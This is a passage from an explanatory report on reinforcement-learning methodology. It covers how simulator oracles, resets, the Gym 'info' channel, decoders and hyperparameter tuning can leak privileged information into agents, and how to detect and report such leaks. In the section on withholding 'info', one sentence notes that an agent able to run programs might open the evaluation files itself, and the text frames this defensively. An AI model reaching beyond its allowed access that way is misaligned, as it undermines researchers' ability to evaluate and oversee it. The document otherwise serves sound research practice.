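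Those bounds count every query as a sample. The 14,339 steps reported for the count agent in Deep Sea include only its real moves and leave out its queries to the true model. The agent's access resembled resets, because the true model could simulate one plan from the current state and then another from the same state. But the agent received only counts, not the next states and rewards that the theorems assume, so the theorems don't measure its advantage. They do show that the same game can be much easier for an agent with access to the simulator than for one without it.

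### The dispute over Go-Explore

A similar question arose over Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, which announced RND, emphasized that the agent sometimes found all 24 rooms without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) then announced in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that their method had solved the game. They reported that the previous best average score was 11,347 points.

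Go-Explore records the states it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. During the search, it returned by restoring a saved simulator state, while agents trained in ordinary episodes had to play their way back to a distant room each time. Critics therefore argued that the two sets of scores were not comparable.

Go-Explore's developers argued that a simulator is there to be used. The first phase uses any available means to find a good sequence of actions, including turning off the game's randomness. The second phase uses imitation learning to train a policy that can carry out the solution reliably. The final policy can play without resets, which is a good answer to the charge that Go-Explore hadn't really learned to play. But the search still isn't comparable with exploration in ordinary episodes, because it relied on resets to find the solution that the policy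 imitates. A 2021 version addressed this objection more directly by using a learned policy to return to promising states.

Critics also objected that Go-Explore recognized states by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 pixels and treating matching images as the same place. One of the developers conceded that this would probably work poorly in three-dimensional games. Yin and colleagues add that Go-Explore's rule for choosing which states to revisit was tailored to the games it played.

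Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of resets more directly, by giving them to ordinary agents. With some probability, an episode began at the usual starting state. Otherwise, it began at the state where the agent was most uncertain, chosen from a random batch of visited states. In Deep Sea, many agents that earned no reward in ordinary episodes easily solved the task with resets. The agents had resets only during training, so the finished agents could act without them.

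### Degrees of prior knowledge

No agent starts with nothing, since someone has to choose its networks, the form of its observations and its reward. AlphaZero is given all the rules, and its designers still call it *tabula rasa*. MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position. A few visit counts may seem like a minor addition compared with a full set of rules.

The amount of knowledge matters less than whether the agent would have it in the situation the claim is about. A chess program can know the rules whenever it plays, so AlphaZero's results support the claim that an agent with known rules can learn to play well. MuZero receives a list of the moves it may make now, but the list doesn't show where an untried move leads. True visit counts contain some information about where untried moves lead, and a robot or a health assistant in the real world would have no true model to provide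 them.

Even an ordinary counter can contain useful knowledge about the task. In the SUBLEQ experiment, Oren and colleagues compared a counter that distinguished every complete state with one that used only an example's input and output before and after the program ran. On the harder task, the agent with the second counter found a correct program much earlier. As an AlphaZero agent, it already had access to the rules, and neither counter added to that access. The second counter did, however, include the designers' judgment about which differences between programs matter.

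The count agent's results therefore don't show that an agent learned from scratch, or that such an agent would need about 14,000 steps to reach the goal in Deep Sea. They can support Oren's narrower claim that the search can guide exploration when its local uncertainty is reliable. They also show that MuZero's networks can learn the task from real transitions, although the true model helped choose which transitions the agent collected.

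The ensemble agent's success on Slide and Mountain Car supports the stronger claim that the method can work with uncertainty learned from the agent's own experience. It doesn't show that the agent could have solved either task on the first attempt, without earlier trials to set its exploration weight.

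## Keeping the true model out of the agent and reporting its use

A researcher can check an agent against the true model without weakening the claim that it learned from scratch, as long as only the researcher sees the results. It is safest to run the checks in a separate program, on saved copies of the agent.

### A separate evaluation program

The evaluation can work as follows:

1. At times fixed in advance, the training program saves the agent's networks, uncertainty estimator and data, then continues.
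2. The evaluation program loads this copy, along with its own simulator and its own random number generator.
3. It puts its simulator into the test states, queries the copied agent, and computes the scores.
4. It writes the scores to a location that the training program can't read, and discards the copy.

Running the evaluation on a copy of the agent, including its simulator and memory, keeps the tests from affecting training. Even a query can change an agent, because some networks keep running averages of their inputs and may update them whenever they make a prediction. If the evaluation uses the agent's own simulator and leaves it in a test state, the agent will continue from that state. Test transitions can also end up in the agent's memory.

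If the researcher evaluates the uncertainty estimates only after training ends, the scores can't influence that run. Checking the scores earlier helps find bugs, but the researcher should then let the run continue to its planned length, because stopping it when the scores look good would be operational use of the true model.

The standard interface for simulated environments makes leaks easy. In Gym and its successor Gymnasium, the environment returns an observation, a reward, end-of-episode signals, and extra values called "info" after each action. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, describes these extra values as "helpful for debugging, learning, and logging" and notes that they may include variables hidden from the agent's observations. On a grid that the agent sees only as images, "info" could contain the agent's exact row and column, and an agent that used them would no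 longer have to learn which images show the same square.

A small piece of code between the environment and the agent can withhold "info" from the agent by passing on only the observation, the reward and the end signals, and sending "info" to the researcher's log. If the agent needs one of the extra values, such as a list of legal moves, the code can pass on that value alone, and the researcher can report it. An agent that can write and run programs might open the evaluation files itself, so those files should be kept on a computer it can't access.

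### Running with the oracle on, off and scrambled

Even a separate evaluation program can affect the agent unnoticed. For example, a training script may lower the learning rate whenever a logged score stops improving, and someone may have added an oracle score to the log. To check for such connections, the researcher trains the agent three times from the same random seed, once with the oracle on, once with it off, and once with the evaluation program shuffling the oracle's answers among the test states. Shuffling keeps the number, format and range of the answers the same but makes most of them wrong.

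If the true model is used only for diagnosis, all three agents take the same actions and have exactly the same weights. The training program can record every action and compute a hash of the weights after every thousand updates. The first mismatch shows where to look for the cause.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three runs match | Nothing from the oracle affected the agent in these runs |
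| On and scrambled match, off differs | Running the evaluation disturbs the agent, but the oracle's answers don't |
| On and off match, scrambled differs | The agent's program uses the answers, but the correct ones happened to change nothing |
| All three runs differ | The answers reach the agent, or the runs aren't reproducible |

The scrambled run is included because the runs with the oracle on and off can be identical even when the oracle affects training. Suppose the training script restarts the agent whenever its true error exceeds a limit. If the error stays below the limit, turning the oracle off changes nothing. Scrambled answers are more likely to push the computed error above the limit and trigger a restart, which would reveal the connection.

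The researcher should also introduce a leak deliberately to check that the comparison can detect it. Adding a millionth of the oracle's error to the learning rate should change the fingerprints almost immediately. If they stay the same, the comparison isn't working.

Matching runs rule out leaks only through the parts of the program that ran. A short test may end before the script first changes the learning rate or reloads a saved agent. The comparison also can't detect whether a researcher chose a different network after looking at the oracle's scores.

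### Differences without a leak

The three runs can differ even if the agent receives no information about the true model. The most common cause is a shared stream of random numbers. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 when the agent tries to cross the ice, and the agent slides if the number is below 0.5. The next two numbers in the stream are 0.31 and 0.82. With the oracle off, the agent gets 0.31 and slides. With the oracle on, the evaluation program first uses 0.31 to pick a test state, so the agent gets 0.82 and crosses. From then on, the two agents learn from different data.

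Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in a comparison between two agents, one of which has an additional network output. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two agents start the task in different places even though they have the same seed. They recommend a separate random stream for each component. Here, the agent, the environment, the evaluation program and the scrambling would each have one. The older Gym documentation likewise tells users to seed the sampling of random actions separately from the environment.

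Patterson and colleagues note that such differences average out over many runs. A researcher who can't separate the streams could therefore compare average results with the oracle on and off, but ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a small leak.

Rounding is another cause, because the order of addition can change a sum. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and a difference in the sixteenth digit can change which of two actions with nearly equal values the agent chooses. Time limits can also cause trouble, because a tree search that plans for 50 milliseconds completes fewer simulations when the evaluation program is using the same processor. For this test, the search should run a fixed number of simulations instead.

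Before looking for leaks, the researcher should run the agent twice with the oracle off. If the two runs differ, the program isn't reproducible, and comparing them with a run that has the oracle on can't yet show whether there is a leak.

### A decoder that changes the agent

A tool for measuring a model's error can also become part of what the agent learns. To measure how far Dreamer's imagined rollouts strayed from reality, Berger and colleagues needed a decoder that turned latent states into body positions. They trained the decoder jointly with the world model, with the simulator's true body positions as targets.

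In joint training, the program adds the two losses and changes the weights to reduce the sum. For a weight w in the world model, the direction of change depends on

∂L(world model)/∂w + ∂L(decoder)/∂w

The second term rewards latent states from which the decoder can recover the true body position. Dreamer normally learns what to represent from images alone, so the true positions are additional information. The policy never received them directly, but they affected the representation it learned from, so this is operational use.

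Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder shapes the latent states. To test whether this mattered, they trained agents with and without it on all four tasks and with both versions of the model, five times per setting. The learning curves were similar, so they conclude that the decoder had a negligible effect on performance.

This is good evidence that the decoder didn't make the agents much better or worse at their tasks. It is weaker evidence about the latent states, because two agents can perform equally well with quite different representations. The main finding concerns the relation between ensemble disagreement and error in those states, and comparing task scores doesn't test whether that relation is the same without the decoder. With only five runs, moderate differences in performance could also go undetected. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100 points,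 a 95% confidence interval for the average of five runs extends about 124 points in each direction.

A stricter method is to block the decoder's gradient by setting the second term above to zero. The decoder still learns from the latent states, but its errors no longer change the world model. Berger and colleagues did this for their ensemble. With the gradient blocked, the researcher can require identical weights instead of similar scores, and can run the scrambled test by training the decoder on body positions from the wrong moments.

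With its gradient blocked, the decoder can still affect the world model if the two share an optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. Many optimizers shrink the combined gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 100, the world model's gradient has length 80, and the decoder's has length 150. The combined length is √(80² + 150²) = 170, so the optimizer multiplies everything by 100/170. This shrinks the world model's gradient to 47, whereas without the decoder it would have stayed at 80. Giving the decoder a separate optimizer, as Berger and colleagues also did for their ensemble, avoids this.

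Blocking the gradient may make the decoder less accurate, since nothing then trains the latent states to contain exact body positions. Some of the measured error would come from the decoder rather than the world model. The rollouts with real images can again put a rough limit on this share. A researcher could also repeat the measurement with the decoder's gradient blocked. If error still grew while disagreement stayed flat, joint training couldn't explain the result.

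The evaluation program can train the decoder without changing the agent, by using saved latent states and the matching body positions after the agent has finished training.

### Choosing the settings

Keeping the true model out of the agent's code is not enough if the researcher chooses the agent's settings by their oracle scores. The simplest rule is to choose settings using only quantities the agent could compute itself, such as its reward or its errors on held-out transitions. The researcher should also decide in advance which oracle scores to report. Otherwise they might try rank correlation, calibration and likelihood, then publish only the most flattering result.

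Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing settings with one set of runs and measuring performance with another set that uses new seeds, because the best score in a comparison is partly luck. Suppose eight settings all have an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. If the researcher tries each setting once, the highest score will be about 64 on average, but new runs with the winning setting will average 50.

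Testing a tuned agent on new seeds removes the luck from its tuning results, but an exploration weight chosen to suit a particular maze still suits that maze. The agent has also benefited from experience that its learning curve leaves out. Trying twenty settings, with ten runs of 45,000 steps each, takes 9 million steps before the tuned agent finds the goal in 14,000. In *Reinforcement learning experiments that matter!*, White criticizes the convention of leaving out this experience under the heading "Tuning does not count". He adds that designers assume they have full access to the place where the agent will work, and that nothing will break when they try bad settings. Both assumptions hold in a simulator but would be dangerous in a water treatment plant.

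One solution is to tune in some environments and test in others. Patterson and colleagues cite the Atari benchmark, whose creators suggested tuning on five games and keeping the settings for all 57. In Deep Sea, a researcher could tune on some arrangements of the actions and test on new ones. Oracle scores are acceptable in the tuning environments, as long as the researcher reports using them. The settings will still reflect some of what the environments have in common, such as the grid size and the single distant reward. Patterson and colleagues warn that little is known about how to choose good tuning environments.

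If a researcher changes the agent after seeing its oracle scores in a test environment, that environment has become a tuning environment, and the final test needs a new one.

Settings can also come from recorded data. White proposes learning a "calibration model" from a system's logs, trying many settings inside it, and using the best one in the real system. His version picks a recorded situation similar to the current one and continues with what happened next in the logs. The simulation stays stable over long periods because it produces only states that occurred. White and his colleagues built such a model of a water treatment plant from one week of logs, with 350,000 samples of 480 sensor readings, to choose the learning rate for an agent that predicts the plant's behavior.

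The method avoids the true model, but it is poorly suited to tuning exploration because its model can only replay recorded states. With nothing new to discover, it can't be used to test whether an exploration weight is large enough to take the agent beyond those states. The logs also came from human operators, so the agent gains some of the operators' knowledge.

When researchers must tune on the test environment, results for a range of settings are more informative than the best result alone. Oren and colleagues varied the exploration weight β on a 30-by-30 version of Deep Sea, with three runs per value, and found that the agent learned the task reliably even as β increased exponentially. This makes it less likely that their method depends on one carefully chosen value, although three runs per value are few.

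### When the agent needs the oracle

Some experiments have to give the agent access to the oracle, as Oren did to test the search separately from the uncertainty estimator. Patterson and colleagues recommend such agents as reference points, because an agent with information the ordinary agent lacks can set a high bar for performance. Every table and figure should label the run with a phrase such as "true counts during planning", so that nobody thinks the agent learned from scratch.

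An experiment that uses the true model also needs an oracle-free run for comparison. The two agents should have the same learned model, form of input, networks, rule for computing training targets and amount of training, and differ only in the source of the uncertainty. The oracle-free agents in Deep Sea don't meet this standard, since they differed from the count agent in their model and several other respects as well as in their estimator.

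Counts and RND produce numbers on different scales, so the same exploration weight β can make one agent explore a lot and have little effect on the other. Patterson and colleagues list removing a component from an agent but keeping the settings tuned with it as a common error in the field. The researcher can tune β for both agents, trying the same number of values for each, and also report the results with the original β.

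Running both agents on the same seeds makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on three arrangements of Deep Sea, the count agent needs 12,000, 18,000 and 9,000 steps, and the oracle-free agent needs 14,000, 21,000 and 10,500. Judged only by their averages, 13,000 and 15,167, the difference could be noise, because each agent's results have a standard deviation of around 5,000. Pairing the runs shows that the oracle-free agent was slower every time, by 2,000, 3,000 and 1,500 steps, and these differences have a standard deviation of only about 760. Three runs are still too few for a firm conclusion, and Patterson and colleagues consider even five insufficient in almost all cases.

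A run with the counts shuffled among the states is also useful here, but for a different purpose. The counts are already known to affect the agent, so this run tests whether their content matters. If the agent explores nearly as well with shuffled counts, it may be benefiting from more varied behavior and not from knowing which states are new.

### A table of access

Seemingly minor details can determine a result. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and got lower scores on HalfCheetah. The published code began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper didn't mention. When they added this phase, the average score closely matched the published one. They argue that anything that improves performance is part of the algorithm and belongs in its description.

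The same applies to information from the true model. A short table can list every component that received any, along with what it received, when and why. The table below covers the Deep Sea experiments in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* and shows where Oren and colleagues disclose each item.

| Component | What it received | When | Why | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the AlphaZero agents | The true next state for every planned action | During planning | AlphaZero plans with known rules | Main text |
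| Local uncertainty in the MuZero agent with uncertainty-aware search | Visit counts for the true states its plans would reach | During planning | To test the search with reliable uncertainty | Appendix; the main text mentions only counts |
| Uncertainty network in the same agent | Training targets based on those counts | During training | To estimate uncertainty beyond the end of the search tree | Appendix |
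| Exploration weight β and the scale of RND | Results of earlier trials in Deep Sea | Before the reported runs | To make the agents explore the whole grid before settling for reward | Appendix; the main text says that β can be tuned |
| The researchers' maps | True visit counts for every square | At several points in one run | To compare them with the agent's uncertainty | Appendix |

Only the maps use the true model for diagnosis. The AlphaZero agents use it to operate, but this is not a problem because the main text reports it and nobody claims that these agents learned the rules.

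The use of the true model to obtain counts is harder to notice. The main text mentions a "reliable uncertainty estimator" and says that the Deep Sea agents use "counts/RND", so a reader could easily assume that the MuZero agent counted the states it had visited, as any agent can. The appendix clearly explains that the agent's plans are run through the true model to look up the counts. One sentence in the main text would have prevented the misunderstanding, for example: "During planning, the MuZero agent receives visit counts for the true states that its planned actions would reach."

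### A robot without a simulator

The last test is to run the agent where no exact simulator exists, so that there is no true model to leak. One example is the racing unicycle robot that Frauenknecht and colleagues present as a success of uncertainty-aware models. Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) describe the experiment in detail in *Learning to Race in Minutes*. The robot, the Mini Wheelbot, drives around a track while a computer records its movements. A computing cluster trains an ensemble on these data, uses the Infoprop method to generate rollouts from the ensemble, trains the policy on them, and sends the improved policy back to the robot.

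The robot learned to take corners within the first five minutes of real driving, completed its first lap after six, and had mastered the track after nine. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes, when its average speed was 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for a conventional controller. It took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which Subhasish and colleagues say is difficult to reproduce in a simulator based on physics alone.

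Frauenknecht and colleagues trained the agent without a physics simulator. They used the simulator MuJoCo to draw the imagined rollouts, but the learned model calculated the movements. An access table would list MuJoCo as a component that received predicted states and returned nothing to the agent.

The robot still didn't learn strictly from scratch. Its training began with one minute of data from a person driving it with a joystick and the conventional controller. The agent also had the track's shape and received the positions of the next 30 points along it, so it only had to learn how the robot moves.

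The result shows that the whole method can work without an oracle, but it provides little evidence of how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. Subhasish and colleagues report a single training run. The conventional controller's speed is also a weak reference, because nobody had designed a controller for this race before. A better comparison would be ten training runs with the uncertainty-based stopping rule and ten without it. At 11 minutes each, these would take less than four hours of driving, plus the time to retrain the models and put the robot back on the track after each crash.

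The uncertainty estimates could be compared with the model's errors on recorded drives it hadn't trained on. These recordings aren't exact, because the robot estimates its own state from its sensors, and the model learns to predict the next estimate. They also contain only situations the robot has been in. For other situations, the best available evidence would be how the same estimator performed in simulated environments, where a researcher could check it against the true model.
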